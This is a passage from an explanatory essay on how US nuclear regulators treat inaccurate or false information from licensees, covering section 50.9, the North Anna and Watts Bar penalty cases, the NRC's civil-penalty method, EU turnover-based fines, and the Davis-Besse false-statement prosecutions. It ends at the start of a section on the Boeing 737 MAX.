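An error can be material even if it doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose a company overstates the flow of an emergency pump, and correcting the figure raises the fuel's calculated peak temperature from 1,700 °F to 1,800 °F. The result is still well below the limit of 2,200 °F. But a reviewer should consider pump flow when she judges emergency cooling, and the smaller margin might make her examine the other assumptions more closely. A wrong serial number for the same pump would usually not be material, unless inspectors needed the number to match the pump with its test record.

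Even under this test, reasonable reviewers can disagree about whether they should consider a small error in a minor input, and a company cannot always predict what they will decide.

### What the company knew

VEPCO's main defence was that it had believed its statements. The Coalition and the NRC accepted this, but the commissioners and the court held that the company's belief made no difference, because a company can make a material false statement without knowing that it is false.

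The licensing board also rejected VEPCO's argument that it had not known about the professor's warning because its engineer never passed it on. The board treated the company as knowing what its employees had learned. Otherwise, managers would have a reason to let bad news reach them slowly, since the delay could help the company avoid penalties.

VEPCO's managers may have been less innocent than the parties agreed. In 2011 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published a May 1977 Department of Justice memo about a criminal investigation of the company. According to the memo, VEPCO's president had told his staff to tell the regulator about the fault by telephone, "to avoid leaking the information to the general public". The company had decided against a voluntary statement because the regulator might then withhold a construction permit.

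The department still decided that it could not prosecute. The regulator's staff had confirmed the fault in June 1973, and as late as 20 July they did not intend to ask the licensing board to reopen its hearings. VEPCO could have called those staff to testify that they had known about the fault and let construction continue. The memo did not affect the civil case, because the Fourth Circuit refused to consider a document that had not been before the NRC.

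This history is a good practical argument for liability without proof of knowledge. If the NRC had needed to prove that VEPCO lied, it would have faced much the same problem as the prosecutors and might well have imposed no penalty. It could much more easily prove that VEPCO had incorrectly stated that no faulting was known or suspected.

### Why the NRC narrowed "material false statement"

After North Anna, the NRC used the label "material false statement" for almost any serious inaccuracy. According to Zech's list, it applied the label in 1980 to a hospital in Alexandria's misstatement of how many cases a doctor had taken part in, and in 1983 to a laboratory manager's deliberate lie to an inspector.

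The NRC changed its approach when it adopted section 50.9 in December 1987. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), the agency secretary's memo recording the commissioners' vote, included a marked-up draft of the explanation for the new rule. In the draft, the NRC conceded that most people equated a "material false statement" with lying, and it feared that some would withhold information to avoid the label. It therefore decided to reserve the label for egregious cases with an element of intent and to handle ordinary errors and omissions under section 50.9.

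A few commenters objected that companies would take more care if the NRC kept the harsh label "material false statement" for a wide range of errors. The agency replied that it could still impose the full range of sanctions under the new rule. A company that filed a wrong pump flow in good faith could still receive a fine, but the NRC would not normally accuse it of making a material false statement. The Department of Justice supported the decision not to define the term, because a separate criminal law also punishes material false statements and people might confuse the NRC's use of the term with the criminal one.

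The change also made it more important to distinguish carelessness from wilfulness. Commissioner Kenneth Carr proposed wording for the rule's explanation that defined "careless disregard" as a reckless or callously indifferent attitude to one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions, which goes beyond simple negligence. An engineer who copies a pump flow from the wrong column of a table is negligent at most. If he signs a statement that he checked 40 calculations when he opened none of them, an investigator could reasonably call that careless disregard, even if all 40 are correct.

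The second paragraph of section 50.9 requires a company to report significant safety information even if nobody has asked for it. This requirement is also less strict than the North Anna decision. Industry commenters complained that "significant" was vague and that cautious companies would flood the NRC with reports. The agency answered that a company has to report only information that it has itself recognised as significant. VEPCO's engineer had not recognised the importance of the professor's warning, so the company might not have broken this paragraph in 1970. It would still have broken the first paragraph in 1973 by filing a report that was wrong about the fault.

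### Corrections and later discoveries

Companies often find their own mistakes after filing. The NRC explains how it treats these mistakes in section 2.3.11 of its Enforcement Policy. The commissioners can depart from the policy because it is guidance, not a regulation.

The NRC generally takes no action over an error if the company promptly finds and corrects it before the NRC relies on the information or questions it. If the error is found after that, the NRC normally takes some action, even if the company then corrects it. The NRC also considers how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the company corrected it, and who found it.

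This gives companies a good reason to keep checking their work after they file it. But the section does not define when reliance begins, and a company usually can't see whether a reviewer has used its numbers yet. A reviewer might use a pump's flow rate in a calculation the day after it arrives, or leave it unread for six months. The company's best course is to correct an error at once, since it gains nothing by waiting.

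Under the policy, the NRC will not normally cite a company for information that was accurate when submitted but that new discoveries or better technology later showed to be wrong, provided that the company corrected it when the new knowledge became available. For example, satellite measurements might later reveal an error that a geologist could not have detected in 1975.

A company that fails to correct an error does not normally commit a separate violation unless it has identified the information as significant. If it has, the NRC may cite it separately for failing to report. The NRC may also treat the original mistake more severely if the company later realised that the submission was wrong and did not correct it, or missed clear opportunities to find the error. In serious cases that raise doubts about the company's trustworthiness, the NRC can change, suspend or revoke its licence.

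The NRC may also reopen a closed enforcement case if someone gave it materially incomplete or inaccurate information about the case or deliberately withheld information.

#### What people say in meetings

The NRC is more lenient about spoken statements, because an engineer answering a question in a meeting cannot check her files first. It will not normally act on an unsworn spoken statement that is wrong unless the speaker showed at least careless disregard, or a company official was giving the NRC significant information. The policy's example is information supporting a request for the NRC to refrain temporarily from enforcing a requirement. Among other things, the agency considers what the speaker should have known, how much time she had to prepare, how formal the conversation was, and whether the NRC could reasonably rely on her answer.

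If the NRC records a statement that contains an innocent mistake and sends the company a transcript or summary, the company has a chance to correct the mistake. If the company does not correct it in time, the mistake can become a violation and the NRC may act.

In November 1981, before the NRC adopted these rules, representatives of Pacific Gas & Electric told NRC staff at a meeting about Diablo Canyon that they had not received drafts of a report, although company officials had received them. According to Zech's list, the NRC issued a notice of violation for the false statement but no fine. Under the present policy, the outcome would depend largely on whether the speakers knew or should have known about the drafts, and on how much the NRC needed to rely on their answer.

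#### The 2026 revision

The NRC's February 2026 revision of its Enforcement Policy appears to have left these rules unchanged. The commissioners gave final approval in late 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). The version that David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, attached to his vote in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* lightly rewords section 2.3.11 but keeps every rule described here. Neither the NRC's announcement of the revision (2026) nor its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), which updated the staff's instructions in July to match the revised policy, lists inaccurate information among the subjects changed.

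The policy could still change. Morgan Lewis notes that the commissioners also told the staff to propose any changes that follow from Executive Order 14300, which prompted the wider rewrite of the NRC's regulations.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a company has applied for a reactor licence and filed an analysis of a pipe break.

Suppose an analyst enters a pump flow of 500 litres per second in a safety analysis, but the test record shows 450. A colleague notices the mistake three days after filing, and the company sends the NRC a corrected analysis within a week of filing. The company broke section 50.9, which requires it to give the NRC accurate information, because the figure was wrong and a reviewer should consider pump flow. But the NRC would generally take no action, because the company corrected the figure before anyone at the agency had used or questioned it.

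**An inspector finds the same error.** This time nobody at the company notices the mistake. Six months later, after reviewers have used the figure in their own calculation, an inspector compares it with the test record. The analyst is no more to blame than before, but the NRC will normally take some action, however fast the company now corrects the analysis. The company will also struggle to argue that the error was hard to detect, because the correct figure was already in its own files.

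**A test result left out as unimportant.** The company tested the pump ten times, and it started eight seconds late once. The engineer in charge blamed a faulty sensor, considered the result unimportant, and reported only the other nine tests. The NRC judges whether information is material by what its own staff should consider, not by what the engineer believed. A reviewer should certainly consider a late start, because the analysis assumes that the pump starts on time. The report is therefore incomplete in a material respect, although nobody meant to hide anything. The company has probably not broken the separate duty to report significant information, because it never identified the result as significant.

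The engineer could have avoided this by reporting all ten tests and explaining why she thought the sensor was faulty. If she had investigated properly and was still wrong, the North Anna decision on expert opinion would probably have protected the company. Her omission would look deliberate if she had written in an email that the NRC would ask awkward questions about the tenth test.

**An estimate overturned by later research.** The company estimated the strongest earthquake likely at the site using the best methods available. Eight years later, geologists find evidence of a much larger one in the distant past. The estimate was sound when filed, so the NRC would not normally cite the company if it corrects the analysis when the new evidence appears. If its engineers read the research, realise that it matters for safety and do nothing, the company loses this protection. It may also have broken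 the duty to notify the NRC within two working days, unless another reporting rule covers the information.

### Is this fair to honest engineers?

One objection to these rules is that they punish people who did nothing wrong. If an engineer who is already careful relies on a calibrated gauge with a hidden defect, citing her employer for the resulting error cannot make her more careful.

The licensing board in the North Anna case accepted that a penalty may not deter innocent acts, but said it can still deter ignorance, because a company that will be penalized for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. This reasoning fits VEPCO, which could have trained its site engineer to pass on a warning about geological faults. It applies to the defective gauge only if the company could have caught the problem by measuring the flow a second way.

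A violation need not bring a heavy penalty. The board declined to suspend VEPCO's construction permits partly because it had found no "concerted, deliberate intention" to break the law, and the court cited the lack of intent when it rejected the complaint that the $32,500 penalty was too small. Under the present policy, the severity level and the size of any fine depend partly on intent. The NRC can excuse a promptly corrected error, issue a notice without a fine, or impose a much heavier penalty on a company that lied.

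I find this reply convincing for companies but less so for their employees. A notice of violation is public, and an engineer's managers may blame her for it even if the NRC does not.

Lester Kornblith, who dissented in part from the licensing board's decision, thought some of VEPCO's statements were excusable because the regulator had changed its reporting requirements several times between 1968 and 1973. He found only six statements false, but he considered one so serious that he would have fined the company $75,000 for it alone. His concern about changing requirements applies today, because the NRC is rewriting its licensing rules while companies prepare applications under them. A company should know how much water its pump delivers, but it may honestly misunderstand what a new rule requires it to report.

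## How the size of a civil penalty is set

To set a fine, NRC staff first grade the violation, which determines a base amount, and then consider how the company behaved. The result is usually no fine, the base amount or twice that amount. The Enforcement Policy sets out this method, and Wright's draft of the 2026 revision gives the details.

### Why a false statement gets a severity level

The NRC assigns a colour to most faults that its inspectors find at an operating reactor. The 2025 version of its policy defined green as very low safety or security significance, white as low to moderate, yellow as substantial and red as high. The staff base the colour on a risk calculation where they can, so a broken pump gets a more serious colour if its failure made damage to the reactor core much more likely. These faults don't normally lead to a fine unless they had actual consequences, such as a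 release of radiation.

A risk calculation is a poor measure of how serious an inaccurate safety analysis is. A wrong number in a report doesn't change the equipment it describes, so the calculated increase in risk may be zero. But the NRC may have approved a design, or decided not to inspect something, because of that number. The agency therefore groups inaccurate information with other violations that impair its oversight, and grades them by severity level, from I (most serious) to IV. It also uses severity levels for wilful violations and for those with actual consequences.

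One episode can get both ratings. If a company maintains a pump badly and then misreports its condition, the staff can rate the maintenance by colour and the inaccurate report by severity level.

### The four levels

The severity level of an inaccurate submission depends mainly on what the NRC would probably have done if it had known the truth, and on whether anyone acted wilfully. The examples in section 6.9 of the policy can be arranged in a small grid by these two factors.

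| What the NRC would probably have done, had it known the truth | Nobody acted wilfully | A company official lied or showed careless disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the company to stop an activity, or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| Reconsidered its position, or made substantial further inquiries | Level III | Level II |

Suppose an operating plant reports a peak fuel temperature of 1,900 °F after a pipe break, but the true figure is 2,300 °F, which is above the limit. Had the NRC known this, it would probably have restricted the plant at once, so an honest error would be a level II violation and a lie by an official would be level I. If the true figure is 2,150 °F, the NRC would more likely have asked for new calculations, so the error would be level III and the lie would be level II.

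Level IV covers smaller effects. For example, reactor operators send the NRC data for performance indicators, which are also colour-coded. Wrong data are a level IV violation if the correct data would have moved an indicator from green to white, and a level III violation if the correct data would have moved it to yellow or red. Minor violations rank below level IV. The company must correct them, but they don't normally lead to enforcement.

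Wright's draft also has a general rule that the 2025 policy lacked. A violation that influenced a decision, such as the grant of a licence, is typically level IV if the NRC would probably have made the same decision without the violation. This rule is hard to reconcile with the examples in section 6.9, which put an error that hid the need for a long inquiry at level III. Under the general rule, the same error would be level IV if the inquiry would have ended in approval anyway. The examples are not binding, so the staff have to use their judgement.

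The staff also have to judge how their own agency would have reacted, sometimes years earlier. A company will find this judgment hard to dispute, because the best witnesses on that question are NRC employees.

### Four decisions

The NRC considers a fine for every violation at levels I to III. If a level IV violation was not wilful and the company deals with it properly, the NRC usually records it only as a short entry in an inspection report.

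The staff first check whether the company has had an "escalated" enforcement action in the past two years, or between the last two inspections if that period is longer. Escalated actions include notices for violations at levels I to III, notices for white, yellow or red findings, fines, and orders to change or suspend a licence, according to the NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions*. If the company has had no such action and the new violation is a level III that was not wilful, the staff consider only how well the company corrected it.

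In all other cases they also decide whether the company deserves credit for finding the problem. A company normally gets credit if its own employees or contractors found the problem before it caused an event, even if they had missed earlier chances to find it. It can also get credit for an error that an inspector found, if nobody could reasonably have expected the company to find it sooner. The company has to present the evidence itself, because the NRC will not investigate whether it deserves credit.

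The staff then ask whether the correction was prompt and comprehensive. For an inaccurate analysis, the company should replace the wrong number, work out how its checkers missed it, and prevent similar mistakes, including at any other plants it runs. It may lose credit for the correction if the NRC has to push it to do this.

The 2026 revision appears to have made the test for prompt correction stricter. Under the 2025 policy, if an inspector found the problem and the company got no credit for finding it, the staff measured promptness from the day the NRC told the company. In Wright's draft, they normally measure it from the day the company first became aware of the problem, so a company that already knows about an error no longer gains time by waiting for an inspector to find it.

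Finally, the staff can raise or lower the result at their discretion. For instance, they can impose a fine where the earlier steps give zero, if they think zero doesn't reflect how serious the case was.

Unless the staff use discretion, the company pays one base amount for each credit they consider and it fails to earn. It therefore pays at most two base amounts when they consider both credits, and at most one when they consider only correction.

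### Watts Bar: how TVA came to owe $145,000

In 2019 the NRC applied this method to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, in a case about the electricity supply at its Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. A reactor that has shut down still needs power for the pumps that cool its fuel, and it normally draws this power from the grid through transformers. At Watts Bar, transformers C and D usually supplied the safety equipment. TVA wanted permission to use transformer A or B instead.

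TVA told the NRC that its analysis showed the power system could cope. But its engineers had left the "fast bus transfer" out of their model. This original feature of the plant quickly switches equipment from one power supply to another. If they had included it, they would have seen that A and B could not count as qualified supplies in one arrangement of the plant's electrical connections.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2019) lists six inaccurate statements. TVA made the first four while seeking an operating licence for Unit 2, and the last two while seeking a change to the licence for Unit 1.

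| Date | What TVA told the NRC | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2010 | An analysis of an accident in one unit, with an orderly shutdown of the other, also covered a sudden shutdown of both | It did not cover that case |
| 31 July 2010 | The power system was adequate for both units in the accidents the NRC had asked about | TVA had not established this |
| 6 December 2010 | The transformers could run all the safety equipment if one unit had an accident and a false signal started the equipment in the other | They did not have the capacity |
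| 6 April 2011 | TVA had done a separate calculation of the electrical load when both units shut down | It had not done one |
| 1 August 2013 | A and B could supply the safety equipment at the right voltage and frequency | They could not |
| 29 January 2015 | Using A or B as proposed would meet the NRC's design rule for electric power | It would not |

The NRC did not accuse anyone of lying, and it traced the inaccurate information to the incomplete model. The April 2011 statement looks the worst, because a company ought to know whether it has done a calculation.

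The errors caused no harm, because TVA never relied on A and B in the problematic arrangement. According to Fox Business' *Federal utility fined $145K for inaccurate nuke plant info*, the NRC said the backup setup would have been inadequate to power safety equipment in some accidents. The agency had also relied on TVA's statements when it licensed Unit 2 and approved the change at Unit 1. The violation was level III because, with accurate information, the agency would have inspected or inquired much further, or reached different conclusions.

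The base amount for level III was $145,000. The policy's table sets a level I amount for each type of licensee, and the level II and level III amounts are 80% and 50% of it. The table in use was probably the one adjusted in May 2018, since the next adjustment listed on the NRC's *Enforcement Policy* page dates from January 2020. The level I amount for a power reactor would then have been $290,000.

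TVA had recently faced escalated enforcement, so the NRC staff considered whether it deserved credit for finding the problem and for correcting it. TVA got no credit for finding the problem, because NRC inspectors had found it in August 2016. It got credit for correcting the problem because it had put caution cards on the relevant switches, changed its operating procedures, revised the calculation and tightened the checks on its letters to the NRC. Because it earned only one of the two credits, the fine was the base amount. The NRC announced that TVA had admitted the violation.

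The NRC based the fine solely on the statement of January 2015, so TVA was not fined for the statements that had helped it get a licence for Unit 2. The NRC did not explain this in its letter, but federal law generally gives agencies five years to seek a civil penalty, and the other statements were all more than six years old. Under a time limit like this, the errors that regulators find hardest to detect are the most likely to escape a fine.

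#### The same error with different conduct

Changing TVA's conduct or record, while keeping the error and the base amount the same, shows what each part of the method is worth.

| What the company does | Fine with a recent escalated action | Fine with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the error itself and corrects it well | $0 | $0 |
| Finds the error itself but corrects it badly | $145,000 | $145,000 |
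| Leaves it for the NRC to find, then corrects it well | $145,000 (the actual result) | $0 |
| Leaves it for the NRC to find, then corrects it badly | $290,000 | $145,000 |

A company with a clean record pays the same whether it or an inspector finds such an error, so the penalty calculation alone gives it no reason to search. The company still has a reason to search because the NRC generally takes no action over an error that the company corrects before the agency has relied on it.

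### How the legal maximum flattens the scale

TVA faced a much larger fine a year later, over a different episode at Watts Bar. During a startup of Unit 1 on 11 November 2015, the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, rose out of control. In an interview that December, the shift manager gave an NRC investigator an incomplete and inaccurate account of the decision to continue the startup. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) treated the inaccurate account as wilful and raised the violation to level II.

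The base amount for a level II violation was by then $240,000. TVA had not found the problem itself and had taken no broad action to deal with the wilfulness, so it earned neither credit and the fine doubled to $480,000. But the law allowed at most $303,471 for a violation lasting one day, so the NRC proposed that amount.

A doubled fine for a level III violation was $300,000, about 1% below the maximum, so an honest error that a company neither found nor properly corrected could bring almost the same fine as a lie. At level I, the base amount was already close to the maximum, so a company that missed both credits would pay hardly more than one that missed a single credit. The scale therefore distinguishes good conduct from bad much less well after a grave violation than after a moderate one.

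The size of a penalty can still depend heavily on what the staff think people knew. The NRC first proposed $903,471 in total, including two fines of $300,000 each for other violations around the startup that it also considered partly or wholly wilful. TVA denied that those violations were wilful. The NRC accepted this in its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) and withdrew both fines, although it still found that the violations had occurred. The $303,471 fine for the shift manager's inaccurate account remained, and TVA did not contest it.

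In 2026 the maximum is $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC did not adjust it for inflation that year, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), which summarizes a Federal Register notice of 1 June. If base amounts are still the same fraction of the maximum, the penalty for a reactor operator that repeated TVA's transformer error today would start at about $185,000.

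The amount depends on when the NRC assesses the fine, not on when the violation happened. According to Morgan Lewis, the commissioners clarified this in the revised policy. The 2025 version still gave the opposite rule, but the NRC seems to have ignored it, since the level III base amount was $145,000 in the 2019 letter and $150,000 in the 2020 letter, although both fines concerned conduct in 2015.

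### Daily penalties

The maximum applies to each day, so a continuing violation can cost far more. The NRC may treat every day as a separate violation if the company knew about a problem of at least level III, had a clear opportunity to correct it and did not. The staff calculate the first day's fine in the usual way, then add an amount for some or all of the remaining days.

If a company's engineers discovered that a pump flow in its safety analysis was wrong, and its managers kept quiet for a year, the penalty at the 2026 daily maximum would be about $136 million. The NRC would probably charge far less, because it sets the daily amount case by case and can go well below the limit. It considers, among other things, the violation's safety significance, how long it lasted, whether managers were to blame, and how the company responded once it understood the problem.

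Daily penalties let the NRC fine companies most heavily for errors they know about. Inspectors found the problem with the transformers six years after TVA's first statement about them, but the NRC did not conclude that TVA had known of the error during that time.

### What the NRC charged in 2025

Fines are uncommon even among the more serious cases. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, two fewer than in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. Of these, 46 concerned users of nuclear materials (such as hospitals and industrial firms), 23 operating reactors and two fuel facilities. Morgan Lewis does not break the actions down by type of violation, so it's unclear from its report how many involved inaccurate information.

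Only 12 of the 71 actions included a fine, and two of those 12 involved wilfulness. The proposed fines totalled $203,400, less than TVA's single fine for the shift manager's account, and averaged about $17,000. None was for a reactor licensee. The five-year average was higher, at $311,400 a year, because reactors accounted for much of the total in 2021.

Another 56 actions were notices of violation without a fine. A company with a clean record avoids a fine for a non-wilful level III violation by correcting it well, even if an inspector found it. The high share of notices without a fine therefore doesn't show that most licensees find and correct violations themselves, though the NRC believes it does and regards it as a good sign. To learn how many violations companies found themselves, the NRC would have to count them separately.

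### A fine that grows with the company

The NRC accounts only roughly for a company's size. It considers the gravity of the violation first and ability to pay second, and its table sets lower amounts for a hospital than for a power reactor. But large and small reactor operators start from the same figure. TVA had revenue of about $11 billion in 2019, so it took in the $145,000 in about seven minutes. The agency doesn't want a fine to put a company out of business or make it harder to operate safely. If it wants to stop an activity, it issues an order instead.

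The European Union instead bases fines on turnover for companies that hold EU-wide authorisations to sell medicines. Under Regulation 658/2007, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover in the previous business year if it intentionally or negligently breaches certain duties, including the duty to give regulators complete and accurate information. The Commission can add up to 2.5% of average daily turnover for each day the breach continues. The EU has been rewriting its medicines law, so these percentages may change.

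For a company with an EU turnover of €10 billion, the limits are €500 million and about €685,000 a day. For one with a turnover of €20 million, they are €1 million and about €1,400 a day. The larger company could therefore pay 500 times as much as the smaller one for the same inaccurate document, even if the document endangered the same number of patients.

The Commission considers much the same factors as the NRC, including the seriousness of the breach, the company's good faith, and how far it cooperated in finding and correcting the problem. But it has no fixed steps for calculating a fine. A reactor operator can estimate its fine with a simple calculation, while a medicine company knows only the upper limit. The EU rules also require at least negligence, so an error that nobody could reasonably have avoided brings no fine. The NRC can penalise such an error, which is easier to defend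 for a fine of $145,000 than for one that could reach €500 million.

Turnover is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford, because a business with large sales may make little profit. It would work especially badly for a company developing its first reactor, which may have raised billions from investors but sold nothing. 5% of its turnover would be close to zero in the years when it files its most important safety analyses.

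## Deception and withheld information: prosecutions and lost permits

The government can impose heavier sanctions than a civil penalty for deliberate deception. The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence and ban people from the industry, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

### Orders and bans

Under its 2025 policy, the NRC can suspend or revoke a licence by order, in addition to a fine or instead of one. The company can normally ask for a hearing before the order takes effect. If the violation was wilful or public safety requires it, the NRC can make the order effective immediately, and the company must stop work before it can argue its case.

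The NRC has been reluctant to revoke reactor licences. In the false-statement cases that Zech listed for Congress in 1986, the only company to lose its licence was American Testing Laboratories. The NRC suspended the licence in June 1983, partly because the laboratory's manager had lied to an inspector, and revoked it that December. Among reactor companies, Consumers Power came closest to losing one in 1979, when the NRC modified its construction permits for the Midland plant in Michigan, partly because the company had misdescribed the fill beneath important buildings. Revoking an operating reactor's licence would also hurt its electricity customers, and the fuel would still need cooling.

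The NRC can more easily bar a person from licensed work. In 1985 it barred the radiation safety officer of a Pittsburgh testing company for lying to inspectors about unqualified staff. For a serious violation by a senior person, the agency starts from a five-year ban, which it can lengthen or shorten. It normally bans people without their own licence only for deliberate misconduct. It typically takes no action against an employee if poor training or procedures caused the mistake, and it rarely fines individuals.

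### What a prosecutor must prove

The NRC cannot prosecute anyone, so it refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. Prosecutors in these cases most often use 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government or to conceal a material fact from it by a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the elements of the crime of making a false statement when it ruled on the conviction of David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made a statement, that it was false or fraudulent, that it was material, that he made it "knowingly and willfully", and that it concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. NRC lawyers attached the opinion to a filing in the agency's own case against Geisen (NRC, 2010).

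Most of this resembles section 50.9, but section 50.9 also covers honest errors, while a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. The Sixth Circuit's model jury instructions also require an intent to deceive for concealment to count as a trick or scheme. The prosecutor must convince every juror beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas the NRC only has to show that a violation is more likely than not.

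Courts let prosecutors prove knowledge indirectly, by showing deliberate ignorance. The judge told Geisen's jury that it could convict him if he was aware of a high probability that the submissions were false and deliberately closed his eyes to it, but that carelessness or foolishness was not enough. For example, an engineer is deliberately ignorant if she suspects that a pump is weak and tells the technician not to send her the test results, but not if she merely forgets to ask for them.

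Prosecutors often settle with a company instead of taking it to trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises good conduct, and the government drops the prosecution if the company keeps its promises for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement, the government promises not to prosecute as long as the company complies with the terms. Under either agreement, the company avoids a criminal conviction, which could lead to the loss of government contracts, and no jury tests the evidence.

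### Davis-Besse: the inspections that missed a hole

In 2001, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy operated the Davis-Besse nuclear plant on the shore of Lake Erie in Ohio. The control rods passed through 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, in the reactor's lid, or head. Early that year, engineers at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around such nozzles. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure inside the reactor could blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape through the hole.

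#### What the NRC asked and what it was told

In an August 2001 bulletin, the NRC asked operators of reactors of this type what inspections of the head they had done in the past four years, what they had found, and whether anything had blocked the view. The agency wanted the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by 31 December. A company that planned to inspect later had to explain why its plant would still meet the rules.

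FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), staff had estimated that a shutdown starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34 and require more spending on replacement electricity.

Between September and November, employees sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant could safely keep running. They wrote that the company had inspected the whole head in 1996, except for a few nozzles in the centre. They also sent a table of results for each nozzle and photographs that they called "representative".

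Staff could inspect the nozzles only by pushing a camera through small holes around the edge of the head, and dried boric acid from leaking cooling water blocked much of the view. The engineer who led the 1996 inspection had estimated that he saw 50% or 60% of the head. For the later trial, an expert went through the videos and counted the nozzles.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it viewed (of 69) | Nozzles the expert could see | Nozzles the expert could see well enough to meet the NRC's standard |
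|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The middle columns are the fairer comparison because the company had not claimed in the table that every view met the NRC's standard. An honest reviewer of a blurry video might count 50 nozzles where an expert counts 43, but it is much harder to explain a count of 45 where the expert counted 23.

The 1996 inspection mattered most, because FirstEnergy's risk analysis depended on it. The analysts assumed that the inspection had found no leaks in the nozzles, so a crack could have started no earlier than May 1996. They calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, and so would not be dangerous until late 2003. But a crack in a nozzle that nobody had seen in 1996 could have started years earlier, and the plant might already have been unsafe. The engineer who had led the inspection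 told the analyst who wrote one of the risk assessments that the assumption was correct.

#### How the truth came out

The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. During the shutdown that followed, workers noticed that one of the cracked nozzles moved. Leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the head's roughly 6-inch-thick carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining no more than 0.38 inches (about 1 cm) thick still held back the cooling water.

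FirstEnergy's employees had lied about how well they had looked for damage, not about this hole, which nobody knew was there. According to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008), an NRC team sent to find the cause of the damage noticed irregularities in the company's answers to the bulletin and reported them to investigators. Without the damage, the NRC might never have compared the letters with the videos.

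#### Who was punished

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, until March 2004. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million for the damage and the false information together. The NRC (2006) called it the largest fine in its history. James Caldwell, the agency's regional administrator, said the NRC would have shut the plant down immediately had it known about the leaks (NRC 2006). The NRC's test for the two highest severity levels is whether it would have taken such action had it known the truth.

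In January 2006 FirstEnergy's subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million, including about $4.35 million for community projects, to defer prosecution until the end of that year. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. It also agreed never to contradict this admission, which prosecutors could use in court if the company broke the agreement. The penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspections, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* compared the penalty with FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million. It equaled about 12 days of that income. Dennis Kucinich, a congressman from Ohio, complained in the same newspaper that prosecutors had charged only mid-level staff.

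Prosecutors charged Geisen; Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's answers. A jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts in October 2007 and acquitted Cook. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service. Siemaszko was also convicted on three counts, and Gibbons (2010) found the evidence sufficient for each in *United States v. Siemaszko*. Four other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements, including Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who had led the 1996 inspection.

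#### Convicted in court, cleared by the regulator

Geisen admitted at his trial that the statements were false but denied knowing it at the time. He said he had relied on the people who prepared the answers, whom he supervised. Prosecutors pointed to emails in which Goyal warned him and others about the need to clean the head. They also showed that in 2000 Geisen had lifted a restriction that Siemaszko had placed on the reactor because of the acid deposits. An investigator testified that Geisen had told him he watched the inspection videos in August 2001, which Geisen denied.

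Some of the evidence was ambiguous. At a meeting in November 2001, Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the 1996 and 1998 videos and skipped segments with large deposits. An NRC employee at the meeting testified that he did not know whether Geisen had skipped them on purpose. He also recalled Geisen saying that the 2000 video was even worse, which someone trying to hide the state of the head would be unlikely to volunteer. The trial judge called it a close case but let the verdict stand, and the appeals court upheld it.

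The NRC had meanwhile banned Geisen and two other managers from the industry for five years, and Goyal for one. Geisen's ban took effect immediately in January 2006, and he challenged it before an NRC licensing board. The agency's staff wanted to pause that case until the criminal trial ended, but the commissioners refused in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006).

After the conviction, the staff argued that the jury had settled the matter. But the jurors had not said whether Geisen knew the truth or had deliberately avoided learning it. Deliberate ignorance was enough for a conviction but not for a ban, because the agency's rule on deliberate misconduct did not cover it, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). The board therefore had to judge the evidence itself. A majority set the ban aside in August 2009, and the commissioners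 upheld that decision a year later.

Geisen thus had a criminal conviction for deceiving the NRC and a favourable ruling from the NRC's own judges. The two results are legally consistent, but the gap in the rule made it harder in one respect to ban someone than to convict him. Geisen gained little from the ruling, since he had already spent more than three and a half years under the ban and his probation also kept him from working for NRC licensees. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) rejected his claim for more than $250,000 in legal costs. The NRC proposed changes to its misconduct rule in 2014 but did not adopt them.

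### Boeing 737 MAX: what the training officials did not know

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

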